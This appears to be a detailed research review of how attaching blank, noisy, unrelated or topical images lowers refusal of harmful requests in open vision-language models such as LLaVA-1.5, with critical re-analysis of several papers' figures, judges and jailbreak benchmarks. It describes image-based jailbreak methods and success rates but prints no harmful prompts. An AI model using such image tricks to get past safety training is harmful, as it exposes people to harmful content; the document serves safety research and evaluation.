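# How blank, noise and unrelated images weaken refusal in open vision-language models

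## How an image enters the model, and how refusal is measured

Vision-language models take text and images as input and answer in text. Most of the open ones, whose weights anyone can download, combine two existing networks, an image encoder and a text model such as Vicuna, which serves as the language backbone. The backbone has normally had some training to refuse harmful requests, and a vision-language model built on it will usually refuse a plainly harmful question typed without an image.

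In some models, refusal weakens when the user attaches a picture, even one unrelated to the question. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, cite two papers from the same year in which a blank image was enough to draw harmful answers. This is odd because a blank image adds nothing to the request and disguises none of the harmful words in the text. Other models show no change, and some refuse more often with an image attached.

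### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is a good starting point because its design is simple and several refusal studies test it. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from the image encoder CLIP, a small connecting network and the chat model Vicuna (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). OpenAI trained CLIP to match pictures with captions. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna 1.5, which was fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2.

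A text model does not work on words as such. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each one. In the LLaVA-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters, every such vector holds 4,096 numbers. A picture has to end up in the same form, which takes four steps:

1. The software pads the picture to a square and scales it to 336 × 336 pixels.
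2. CLIP divides the square into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. That makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches, and CLIP computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each. LLaVA-1.5 takes these vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer.
3. The connecting network, which has two layers, converts each vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096.
4. The 576 results, known as image tokens, take their places in a row with the vectors for the user's words. The backbone processes the whole row and produces its answer one token at a time.

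(The vector lengths and the padding come from *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, and the count of 576 from *Imp* (2024), a paper on small models for phones.)

The original LLaVA had an even simpler connector, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes as H = W · Z. Here Z is the encoder's output, W is a single learned matrix and H is the set of image tokens. In both versions, the image and word tokens then pass through the same layers and the same attention, through which each position draws on earlier ones. A short question may take up thirty tokens, so image tokens can easily make up most of the sequence.

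MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP also have versions built on Vicuna, but they condense the image much further. Both place a small network called a Q-Former between the encoder and the backbone. It has a fixed set of learned queries, each of which gathers information from the encoder's output and produces one vector. *Semantic Equitable Clustering* (2024) lists 32 such vectors for InstructBLIP and 32 for BLIP-2, the earlier model from which MiniGPT-4 took its Q-Former. *MiniGPT-4* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a single linear layer that then converts the vectors for Vicuna. InstructBLIP's Q-Former also reads the user's instruction, a change that Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) made in *InstructBLIP* so that it would extract the features relevant to the task. This complicates refusal experiments, because if a researcher attaches the same blank image to a hundred questions, InstructBLIP's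 backbone still receives a hundred different sets of image vectors, each influenced by the wording of the question.

### A blank canvas still fills the image slots

*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) notes that LLaVA-1.5's encoder works at one fixed resolution. A plain white square therefore goes through the same steps as a photograph. CLIP computes 576 vectors for it, the connector converts them, and the backbone receives 576 image tokens that a text-only question would not include. Even a blank image is thus a large input, and of a kind that was not part of the backbone's text-only training.

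In newer models, the number of image tokens can vary with the size of the image. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, blank squares of 256, 512 and 1,536 pixels a side. These became 64, 256 and 2,304 image tokens, or one token per 32 × 32 pixel block. Two studies that test such a model with a "blank image" may therefore have given it very different numbers of image tokens.

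Zhang and colleagues list four other things that change together when a picture is attached: the provider's preprocessing, how the software arranges the request into a sequence, whether the image encoder runs, and how many image tokens enter the input. Outside researchers cannot separate these changes on a commercial service, but they can hold some of them constant by running an open model on their own machine.

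### What visual training changes

The refusals come from the backbone, which learned them from text before it had any connection to an encoder. Visual training then teaches the combined system to talk about pictures. The training sets for these three models consist mainly of captions, picture descriptions and questions about pictures, and refusing harmful requests is not one of the tasks. (LLaVA-1.5's mixture also includes ShareGPT, a collection of text conversations with ChatGPT, which may contain some refusals.)

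How much of the backbone survives this training depends on the model.

| Model | Image tokens | What visual training updates | Backbone weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | the connector, then the connector and the backbone together | changed |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32 | one linear layer | as before |
| InstructBLIP | 32 | the Q-Former | as before |

The first of LLaVA's two training stages trains only the connector, on pairs of images and captions. The second trains the connector and the whole language model together on instructions about images, with 665,000 examples for LLaVA-1.5. The image encoder stays frozen in both stages. MiniGPT-4 has far fewer trainable parameters, about 3 million out of 8 billion by the count in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024).

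When a question comes without an image, MiniGPT-4 processes it with the original Vicuna, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a Vicuna that visual training has altered.

### Counting lost refusals

The basic measure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge marks as answered. Papers usually call it the attack success rate or unsafe rate. Refusal loss is the rise in that rate, in percentage points, when researchers add an image to an unchanged harmful text. The text-only baseline is the same vision-language model's rate on the same text without an image.

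In an invented example, a researcher puts 100 harmful questions to a model as plain text, and the model answers 8 of them. When the researcher attaches a white square to the same questions, the model answers 25. The harmful-compliance rate has risen from 8% to 25%, so the refusal loss is 17 percentage points. The rate has also roughly tripled, but ratios can make small changes look large when the baseline is close to zero. An increase from 1 answer to 3 would triple the rate as well.

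Because the questions are the same in both runs, the researcher can look at each one individually. Suppose 19 questions went from unanswered to answered and 2 went the other way. With *n* questions in all,

refusal loss = 100 × (newly answered − no longer answered) / *n* = 100 × (19 − 2) / 100 = 17 points.

Zhang and colleagues test such results with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions whose outcome changed, here 21 of the 100. If the image made no difference, each of the 21 would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 2 would occur about once in 4,500 trials.

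The baseline also limits how large an effect an experiment can find. If a model already answers 90 of the 100 questions as plain text, an image can lower its refusal rate by at most 10 points. Baselines also drift between runs. Zhang and colleagues found that replies varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so they collected both sides of every comparison in a single job.

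### Three comparisons that papers often merge

The claim that a model "becomes less safe with vision" can rest on quite different experiments.

One experiment compares the original backbone with the tuned model on text alone. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) took Llama-2-Chat, a text model that Meta had already trained for safety, and put it through LLaVA's visual training after filtering unsafe examples out of the data. They tested it on harmful text before and after this training. Because the tests include no images, any difference comes from changes training made to the weights. For MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, this difference should be zero, provided the prompt format stays the same, because their backbones never changed.

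Another experiment keeps the tuned model fixed and runs it with and without an image. Zhang and colleagues run the cleanest version. The text is byte-identical in both conditions, and within a condition every question comes with the same image file, which they verified by comparing file hashes. The file therefore cannot carry information about any particular question, and any change in refusals comes from attaching the image.

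The remaining design puts the harmful content in the image instead of the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, pair pictures of harmful activities with one fixed, neutral question about the activity shown. A model that answers may have failed to recognise the activity. The neutral question cannot measure refusal loss, because it contains no harmful text of the kind the model's backbone learned to refuse. Li and colleagues separately test direct harmful questions, which can measure it, with no image, a blank image, Gaussian noise (random pixel values) and several other kinds of picture.

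To isolate the effect of an image's presence, a study has to add the image to unchanged text and keep the model fixed. Much of the literature doesn't make this comparison so cleanly. Liu, Shang and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 under five conditions: the original picture, a blank one, the original with Gaussian noise added, a written caption in place of the picture, and the question alone. Comparing the blank condition with the question alone properly measures how much refusal is lost when an image is added. But they describe the text-only runs as a test of the "backbone LLMs", which isn't quite right, because those runs use the language model after LLaVA's visual training had altered it. Their figures therefore don't show how far LLaVA has moved from the original Vicuna. A repair that makes LLaVA refuse as often with an image as without one restores the tuned model's baseline, which may or may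 not match Vicuna's.

Lee and colleagues' tuned model complied more often on multimodal safety benchmarks than on text-only ones. That gap is not a refusal loss either, because the two sets contain different questions, and some of the multimodal ones put the harmful content in the image.

### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Every refusal rate depends on an automatic judge because there are tens of thousands of replies, too many to read by hand. The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which searches a reply for phrases such as "I cannot". It misses refusals in unusual wording and mistakes some harmful answers for refusals. Zhang and colleagues found ten replies from Qwen3-VL that opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful material. Li and colleagues first sort replies with a list of 17 phrases, then have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, recheck those marked as compliant. They also use the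 list as a quick indicator of refusal in one analysis of the models' internals. GPT-4o labels the replies for the refusal rates that compare image conditions.

A classifier is a model trained specifically to sort content. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, to detect harmful replies, and a keyword rule to count refusals of harmless questions. The third option is a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions. Liu, Shang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way and counted a safe reply as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to grade harm and refusal separately, with different instructions for each.

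Keyword rules and harm classifiers can score the same reply differently because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers. A model given a white square may just describe it. Liu, Li and colleagues show InstructBLIP replying "yes" to a question that asked for a detailed explanation, and Zhu and colleagues saw repetitive or irrelevant text from MiniGPT-4 before its final round of training. An off-topic reply contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword rule counts it as compliance, while a harm classifier labels it safe. If the study treats safe replies as refusals, it then counts the off-topic reply as a refusal.

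In the invented case, suppose the model left 75 questions unanswered with the white square attached, refusing 65 and describing the empty picture for the other 10. A harm judge would give 25% compliance and a refusal loss of 17 points. A keyword rule would give 35% and 27 points because it would count the 10 descriptions as compliance. Zhang and colleagues count an empty reply as a refusal. They also acknowledge that a yes-or-no outcome hides partial help and answers that redirect the question.

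Absolute rates are therefore a poor basis for comparing papers. Zhang and colleagues found that judges' rates differed by a factor of two to four on identical stored replies, mostly because the judges disagreed over whether half-finished code counts as harmful. A difference measured by one judge is more reliable, but only if that judge errs equally with and without an image, and an image might change the style of a reply enough to affect the judge's error rate. Zhang and colleagues checked gpt-5-mini against human labels on 100 replies to harmless questions. It overcounted refusals by 4.1 points for text and 7.8 points for images, a gap of 3.8 points with a 95% interval from −8.3 to +15.9. The images in that sample carried part of the request, so the result may not carry over to blank, noise or unrelated images. Overcounting refusals more with images would hide a refusal loss rather than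 create one, but the interval also allows for an error in the other direction. Judge error could explain a five-point shift measured by a single judge, but a thirty-point shift would be hard to explain that way.

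## The same harmful question with and without a blank or noisy image

Liu and colleagues cite two papers from March 2024 for the effect of a blank image, but only one of them used a blank image. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) attached one to harmful instructions. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed the photographs that accompanied harmful questions. Liu and colleagues later made both comparisons on the same questions and added a noisy version of each picture.

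### A blank canvas attached to 750 instructions

Li and colleagues' paper is mostly about an attack, but it first analyses the effect of blank images. They had GPT-4 write 750 harmful instructions, 150 each on animal abuse, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and violence. They gave six vision-language models each instruction without an image, then with a blank image of 500 × 500 pixels, then with a photograph of the harmful subject. They also gave the instructions to each model's original text backbone. To judge the responses, they used Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on human ratings of harmful replies.

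The table gives harmful-compliance rates in per cent, and the refusal loss with the blank image in percentage points.

| Model | Original backbone | Text-only baseline | Blank image | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, fully tuned | 28.93 | 26.13 | 54.13 | 28.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA | 28.93 | 26.67 | 51.73 | 25.06 |
| MiniGPT-v2, LoRA | 0.13 | 8.67 | 34.00 | 25.33 |
| MiniGPT-4, backbone frozen | 0.13 | 2.80 | 8.80 | 6.00 |
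| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.50 | 0.00 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| GPT-4V | 1.07 | 4.80 | 3.87 | −0.93 |

(LoRA is a cheaper form of training that adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights as they were.)

LLaVA-1.5 answered 196 of the instructions as plain text and 406 with the canvas attached. Its refusal rate fell by 16 points for animal abuse and 40 for privacy violation, so the effect varies considerably by subject even within one prompt set. All six models answered more often with photographs of the harmful subject than with the canvas, and LLaVA-1.5 answered 68.13% of the instructions when given the photographs.

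The increases printed in the paper differ from those above because Li and colleagues measure them from the original backbone. For MiniGPT-v2 with a blank image, they report a rise of 33.87 points. Of these, 8.54 were already present when the tuned model received text alone, and the image added the other 25.33.

Refusal weakened least in MiniGPT-4 among the four open models, but its result may be the most informative. Li and colleagues used a version built on Llama-2-Chat instead of Vicuna, and visual training left Llama-2-Chat's weights unchanged. The model still answered 66 instructions with a blank image, up from 21 without one. The paper doesn't give the per-question results needed for an exact McNemar test, but the totals put an upper bound on the p-value. In the least favourable case, no instruction was answered in both runs, so 66 changed one way and 21 the other. Chance would produce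 a split at least that uneven less than once in 100,000 trials.

MiniGPT-4's baseline is higher than expected, though. With frozen weights, the first two columns should match, but Llama-2-Chat answered 1 instruction and MiniGPT-4 answered 21. The most likely reason is a difference in prompt format. If format alone can add 20 answers, it might also explain some of the 45 that came with the blank image, since attaching a picture usually changes how the software formats the request.

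MiniGPT-v2 has the same backbone, altered by LoRA, and lost 25 points. Li and colleagues conclude that the more weights visual training changes, the less of the safety training survives. The comparison is suggestive, but MiniGPT-v2 also has a different connector and different training data. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 are a closer match, and the gap between full training and LoRA is only 3 points. On plain text, the fully tuned LLaVA-1.5 complied slightly less often than the original Vicuna, so any damage visual training did to its refusals on these instructions appeared only when an image was present.

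Of the two commercial models, GPT-4V showed no loss of refusal, answering 36 instructions as text and 29 with the canvas. Gemini Pro Vision answered none as text and 175 with the canvas, but the zero is suspicious because the text version of Gemini Pro answered 7.5%. Google's service may have treated requests without an image differently, which outsiders could not check.

Li and colleagues also compared their judge with three human annotators on replies from LLaVA-1.5. The judge's rates were within 3.4 points of the annotators' in every category. However, the replies came from the full attack, where about 90% were harmful, so the comparison didn't test the judge on replies to plain text and blank images, where harmful and harmless replies are much more evenly mixed. The rates can also match even when the judge and annotators disagree about individual replies.

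### Taking the photograph away

Gou and colleagues used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful questions paired with harmless pictures. A model can answer each question without looking at the picture, but the pictures are related to the questions. For example, one question asks how to hurt people with skis, and its photograph shows a skier. They therefore count as topical images in this report.

Five open models answered the questions with and without the pictures. GPT-4 graded the replies, and people then checked its grades. Under the grading instructions, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any guidance on harmful behaviour, even alongside a warning not to do it. Gou and colleagues turned off random sampling, so chance variation between runs should be small.

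Without pictures, nearly 100% of replies were harmless in every model. With pictures, the figure was around 20% in four of the five. The exact values appear only as bars in a chart, but subtraction recovers the with-picture rates, because Gou and colleagues also report each model's score after a correction and the size of the improvement. Converted to harmful compliance, they are:

| Model | Harmful compliance with the original picture (%) |
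|---|---|
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 83.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 81.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.5 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 73.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 34.3 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B's refusal loss is therefore just under 80 points, and the losses of ShareGPT4V-7B and mPLUG-Owl2-7B are probably about as large. Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, lost less than half as much. The experiment had no blank-image condition, so it cannot separate the effect of having an image from the effect of what the image shows. The five models did not include MiniGPT-4, and neither Li and colleagues nor Gou and colleagues tested InstructBLIP.

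A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to that separation. The correction, ECSO, asks the model whether its reply is harmful. If the model answers yes, ECSO has it describe the picture in words and answer again from the description alone, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical. With ECSO, 91.8% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies on VLSafe were harmless. When Gou and colleagues kept the picture alongside the same description in the last step, the figure fell to 85.6%. The description already covered the picture's main content, so most of the 6.2-point drop probably comes from the image input itself. The drop is small compared with the main experiment's, but here the prompt explicitly asked for a safe answer.

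Gou and colleagues also found that attaching a picture had little effect on how well the models recognised harmful replies. They collected 1,000 replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them harmful, and asked each model to classify them. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right 95.0% of the time with the pictures attached, and removing them made little difference. The test was fairly easy because the harmless replies were answers to LLaVA's ordinary training questions and the harmful ones were answers to safety benchmark questions, so a model could score well by identifying the topic alone. Even so, the result suggests that the image interferes more with refusing than with telling harmful text from harmless text.

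### Five versions of each input

To explain the loss as well as measure it, Liu and colleagues ran every question under the five conditions introduced earlier and compared the models' activations across them.

The experiments covered LLaVA-1.5 at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and ShareGPT4V, a related 7-billion-parameter model trained on more detailed captions. All three models combine CLIP with Vicuna. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the judge throughout.

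One prompt set was again VLSafe. The other, JailbreakLLMs, began as 390 prompts that Liu and colleagues describe as jailbreaks gathered from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets. They dropped two topics that had little to do with safety, leaving 330 prompts, and paired each with a photograph from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

Each cell below gives the harmful-compliance rate in per cent, with the change from text alone in brackets. In the three image columns, this change is the refusal loss.

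| Prompts and model | Text alone | Text and caption | Blank image | Picture with noise | Original picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VLSafe** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 5.52 (+3.61) | 56.87 (+54.96) | 57.21 (+55.30) | 61.53 (+59.62) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.68 | 1.25 (+0.57) | 38.51 (+37.83) | 32.88 (+32.20) | 31.80 (+31.12) |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13 | 5.32 (+1.19) | 52.36 (+48.23) | 55.29 (+51.16) | 57.09 (+52.96) |
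| **JailbreakLLMs** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.73 | 4.85 (−7.88) | 23.94 (+11.21) | 25.76 (+13.03) | 21.52 (+8.79) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3.03 | 1.82 (−1.21) | 16.29 (+13.26) | 14.77 (+11.74) | 12.42 (+9.39) |
| ShareGPT4V | 10.23 | 8.33 (−1.90) | 23.86 (+13.63) | 24.24 (+14.01) | 19.32 (+9.09) |

Models refused less often in all 18 cells with an image. On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered about one in fifty questions when given only text and more than half when a blank image was attached.

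The captions are a good control because they give the model much of what the photograph depicts, but in words and without image tokens. On VLSafe, the caption raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate by less than 4 points, while the photograph raised it by almost 60. On JailbreakLLMs, the captions lowered the rate in all three models. So the subject of the picture, as far as a caption can convey it, explains very little of the loss. The blank-image column supports this, because most of the loss on VLSafe remains when the picture shows nothing.

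### The loss depends heavily on the questions

With a blank image, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 55 points on VLSafe and 11 on JailbreakLLMs. The model and judge were the same and both images were blank, so the difference must come mainly from the questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B left 87% of the JailbreakLLMs prompts unanswered when they were given as plain text, so the drop there could have been much larger.

It is less clear why VLSafe's questions are so sensitive. Many concern things that might appear in an ordinary photograph, such as skis or a train. LLaVA's visual training consists largely of helpful answers to questions about such scenes, so attaching any image, even a blank one, may make a harmful question about skis look more like that training data. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but one could do so by sorting questions by how closely they resemble visual training data.

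Li and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and with their instructions the loss from a blank canvas was 28 points. The three losses for this model with a blank image are therefore 11, 28 and 55 points. Li and colleagues used a different judge, which may explain part of the spread, but the 11- and 55-point figures came from the same judge. A single figure for the effect of a blank image on LLaVA therefore means little unless the prompt set is also given.

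The benefit of a larger model also seems to depend on the benchmark. On VLSafe, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 lost 31 to 38 points, while the smaller version lost 55 to 60. On JailbreakLLMs, the two differed little. The larger model lost about 2 points more than the smaller one with a blank image and about 1 point less with noise.

### When the blank image does more than the picture

In four of the table's six rows, models gave more harmful answers with a blank image than with the original picture. The largest gap was for LLaVA-1.5-13B on VLSafe, at 38.51% with the blank image and 31.80% with the original. The original picture drew more harmful answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V on VLSafe, by about 5 points each.

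The smaller gaps are hard to interpret without paired results. On JailbreakLLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 79 prompts with the blank image and 71 with the photographs, but the published totals don't show how many prompts it answered both times. If it answered the same 71 both times and 8 more with the blank image, chance would produce a split as uneven as 8 to 0 about once in 128 trials. If the two groups of answered prompts didn't overlap at all, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 79 to 71 more than half the time.

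All three models show the same order on JailbreakLLMs, which makes pure chance less likely. But the models are closely related and were tested on the same prompts and photographs, so their results are not independent. The safest reading is that a photograph's content is not needed to weaken refusal and does not reliably weaken it further.

### How much weight the rates can bear

For the noise condition, Liu and colleagues added noise to real photographs, which they describe as an attempt to destroy the photographs' meaning. A skier may still be recognisable in a noisy photograph. The noise column therefore cannot show how a model would respond to an image of purely random pixels, and it is not very surprising that its results are close to those in the other two image columns.

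It is also unclear how the JailbreakLLMs photographs relate to their prompts. According to one passage of the paper, Liu and colleagues retrieved a related COCO image for each prompt, but according to another, they retrieved one at random. The 9-point losses are evidence about unrelated images if the choice was random, and about related ones if it was not. This uncertainty does not affect the blank-image figures.

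These results also rest on a single judge, and results on VLSafe suggest how much that could matter. Gou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same VLSafe questions and pictures. Gou and colleagues' figures imply 79.5% harmful compliance, while Liu and colleagues report 61.53%. For ShareGPT4V, the two studies differ by 26 points. GPT-4's strict grading instructions probably account for some of the difference, although the prompt format and generation settings may have differed too. Both studies found almost no harmful answers on text alone, so they differ on whether adding the pictures raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful compliance by nearer 60 points or 80. No plausible judge error would bring either figure close to zero.

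A less obvious problem is that the columns don't all cover the same questions. Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of each prompt set to build a correction method, which leaves 888 VLSafe questions and 264 JailbreakLLMs prompts. Some of the published rates fit the full sets and others only the reduced ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B's 56.87% with a blank image is 505 out of 888, and no whole number out of 1,110 gives that percentage. Its 61.53% with the original picture is 683 out of 1,110 and fits no whole number out of 888. (Two of the VLSafe rates, 1.25% and 4.13%, fit neither total and may be misprints.)

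This hardly affects the main result. LLaVA-1.5-7B's text-only rate of 1.91% and its blank-image rate both come from the same 888 questions, so the totals don't affect its blank-image loss of 55 points. The loss with the original picture does mix the two totals. But even if the model had answered all 222 questions that Liu and colleagues set aside, it would still have answered 461 of the remaining 888, and the loss would be 50 points.

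The mixed totals matter more for the comparison of blank images with original pictures. LLaVA-1.5-13B's blank-image rates fit the reduced sets in both halves of the table, while its original-picture rates fit the full sets. Setting questions aside at random would typically shift the VLSafe rate by less than a percentage point, too little to explain a gap of almost 7 points. The paper doesn't say how the questions were chosen.

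Liu and colleagues give no paired test for the refusal losses either, but the totals again make chance an unlikely explanation. The evidence is weakest for the original photographs on JailbreakLLMs, where LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 42 of the 330 prompts as text and 71 with photographs, and ShareGPT4V went from 27 to 51 out of 264. Even if no prompt was answered in both runs, chance would produce a split as uneven as either of these less than once in 100 trials.

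The text-only column shows the tuned LLaVA, not the original Vicuna. The other two papers suggest that the distinction is minor for this model. On Li and colleagues' instructions, the original Vicuna complied 2.8 points more often than the tuned LLaVA-1.5. The difference went the other way when Gou and colleagues used the original Vicuna in the last, text-only step of their correction, where the share of harmless replies on VLSafe rose from 91.8% to 93.3%. For InternLM-XComposer, the same substitution made a difference of 7.4 points, so the tuned model's text-only rate is not always a good stand-in for the backbone's.

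The version of Liu and colleagues' paper published at the ACL 2025 conference leaves every rate in the table unchanged. It adds a limitations section that covers the scope of their correction method and the resources it needs, but not the single judge, the noise or the mixed totals.

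## Whether the kind of image matters: blank, noise, photographs and topical pictures

Liu and colleagues found that a blank image weakened LLaVA's refusals about as much as a photograph did, but their photographs were harmless. A picture of the harmful subject might weaken refusals more. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison of image types with their benchmark, JailBreakV-28K. They concluded in *JailBreakV* that the type of image hardly matters, but their own figures only partly support this.

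### Five thousand texts, four images each

Luo and colleagues studied whether prompts that draw harmful answers from text models also work on vision-language models. They used known attack methods to turn 2,000 harmful questions into 89,940 prompts. They then ran the prompts on eight text models, used Llama Guard to judge the replies, and kept the 5,000 prompts that had worked on the most models.

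The study then paired each of these texts with four images: a blank one, random noise, a photograph from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and a picture that the image generator Stable Diffusion made from keywords in the text. The ImageNet photographs count as unrelated images and the generated pictures as topical ones. Ten open models received all 20,000 pairs, and Llama Guard again judged the replies.

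The table gives harmful-compliance rates in per cent. The last column is for the text backbone alone, without an image.

| Model | Blank | Noise | Unrelated photograph | Topical picture | Backbone, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 92.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 66.1 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 84.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 27.3 | 32.0 | 26.7 | 30.3 | 92.7 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 56.3 | 57.1 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 84.0 |
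| Average of all ten models | 57.3 | 56.8 | 54.3 | 57.6 | – |

LLaVA-1.5-7B's four rates lie within 3.3 points of each other, and those of the 13-billion-parameter version within 1.6. Luo and colleagues measure the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. They report an average of 9.0, call it small, and conclude that success depends on the text and not on the type of image.

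Luo and colleagues sort the texts into three groups by attack method, and the 9.0 matches the average coefficient of variation over the 30 combinations of model and group. Without that split, the average over the ten models is only 3.4. LLaVA-1.5-7B's four rates, for example, have a mean of 61.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3, which gives a coefficient of 2.2. The 30 individual values run from about 1 to 35. The highest is for Qwen-VL-Chat on a group where it answered between 3.2% and 8.5% of the texts, so a few extra answers made a large relative difference.

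A bigger problem with using this number to argue that images don't matter is that it compares the four kinds of image only with each other. If all four reduced refusal by the same amount, the coefficient would be zero, however large the reduction. Luo and colleagues never ran the ten vision-language models on the texts alone, so their data cannot show whether adding an image weakens refusal.

### Texts that leave little refusal to lose

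Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 92.7% of the texts, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it, gave them to about 60% when an image was attached. This gap is weak evidence that images make models safer, because Vicuna-7B was one of the eight models that Luo and colleagues used to choose the texts. Prompts that failed to draw a harmful answer from Vicuna-7B were less likely to enter the benchmark, so its rate on the chosen texts is bound to be high. The paper prints the same 92.7% in its tables of backbones and selection models, so the figure may even come from the replies that decided the selection.

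Vicuna-13B was not among the eight, and its rate of 84.0% is still well above LLaVA-1.5-13B's rate of about 65%. But this gap combines the effects of the image and LLaVA's visual training.

The selection also leaves little refusal for the four image types to remove. The type of image would probably matter more for texts that the model handles better, and comparing the three groups of texts gives a rough check of this.

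Luo and colleagues call the largest group Template. Its texts place the harmful question inside a ready-made frame or add a string of characters to it. Persuade rewrites the question as a persuasive appeal, and Logic disguises its wording or changes its reasoning. The published totals imply that about 340 of the 5,000 texts are in Persuade and about 75 in Logic, so the overall rates mostly reflect Template.

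On Template, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 62.9% of the texts when they came with unrelated photographs and 65.2% when they came with topical pictures, a difference of 2.3 points. On Persuade, where it answered far fewer texts, the rates were 26.3% and 36.3%, a difference of 10 points. On Logic the difference was 13.5 points, but Logic has so few texts that this is only about ten more answers. LLaVA-1.5-13B shows the same pattern, with differences of 0.8 points on Template, 7.7 on Persuade and 10.8 on Logic.

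The topical picture also weakened refusal more than the unrelated photograph in all ten models, by 1.5 to 6.2 points overall. The ten results are not independent, because the models answered the same texts and several share a backbone, but chance alone would rarely produce such agreement. The difference could come from the pictures' subject or from how they were made, because all the topical pictures came from an image generator, all the unrelated ones came from a camera, and there were no generated unrelated pictures as a control.

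Unrelated photographs, too, weakened refusal slightly less than blank images did. The widest gap was in Qwen-VL-Chat, which answered 45.6% of the texts with a blank image and 36.8% with a photograph. That difference of 440 texts out of 5,000 is evidence against the claim that the image type makes no difference.

### InstructBLIP and the missing refusals

The largest gap in any group appears in InstructBLIP-7B on the Persuade texts. It answered 32.7% of them with photographs, 44.1% with topical pictures, 52.6% with blank images and 53.5% with noise. That is roughly 112 texts with photographs and 180 with blank images. Even if no text drew a harmful answer with both, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 5,000 trials. InstructBLIP-13B shows a similar gap, answering 36.3% with photographs and 56.7% with blank images.

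Photographs may have made InstructBLIP either refuse more often or give more off-topic replies. Llama Guard marks both kinds of reply as safe, and Luo and colleagues don't separate them.

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a broad benchmark of 21 models, includes a test in which models continue 80 toxic sentence openings, first as plain text, then with unrelated images, and then with topical pictures from Stable Diffusion. The test measures how toxic the continuations are and, separately, how often the model refuses or warns about the content. The images evidently changed what InstructBLIP wrote without making it refuse. Its refusal rate was 0.0% in all three conditions, but its average toxicity, as scored by the automatic rater Perspective API, fell from 0.717 with text alone to 0.623 with unrelated images and 0.631 with topical ones. Scores from a second rater also fell.

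Three further tests in *MultiTrust* put harmful content in the image. InstructBLIP refused none of those requests either, but it gave harmful answers to only 15%, 42% and 19.1% of them, so most of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found many such replies across models and attribute them to requests so complex that the model loses track of what it should do.

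Off-topic replies are therefore the likelier explanation for the gap on Persuade. InstructBLIP has something to describe in a photograph but not in a white square or random pixels. This would also explain why blank and noise images gave such similar rates in the 7-billion-parameter model. It remains an inference, because continuing a toxic sentence is a different task from answering a persuasive request. Settling it would require reading InstructBLIP's replies to the Persuade texts.

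InstructBLIP refused none of the sentence openings without an image, although its backbone is an unaltered Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5-7B, also built on Vicuna, refused 68.8% of them as plain text. Prompt format could explain why InstructBLIP refused none. Adding an image can't lower a refusal rate that is already zero, and InstructBLIP's rates in JailBreakV-28K probably measure how well it follows long and convoluted instructions more than how safe it is.

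### Fading the harmful picture in

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, tested the effect of image content more directly on LLaVA-1.5-7B by changing the picture and keeping the text the same. They used HADES, a dataset of 750 harmful instructions that Li, Guo and colleagues wrote for their blank-image study, together with generated pictures of each instruction's subject.

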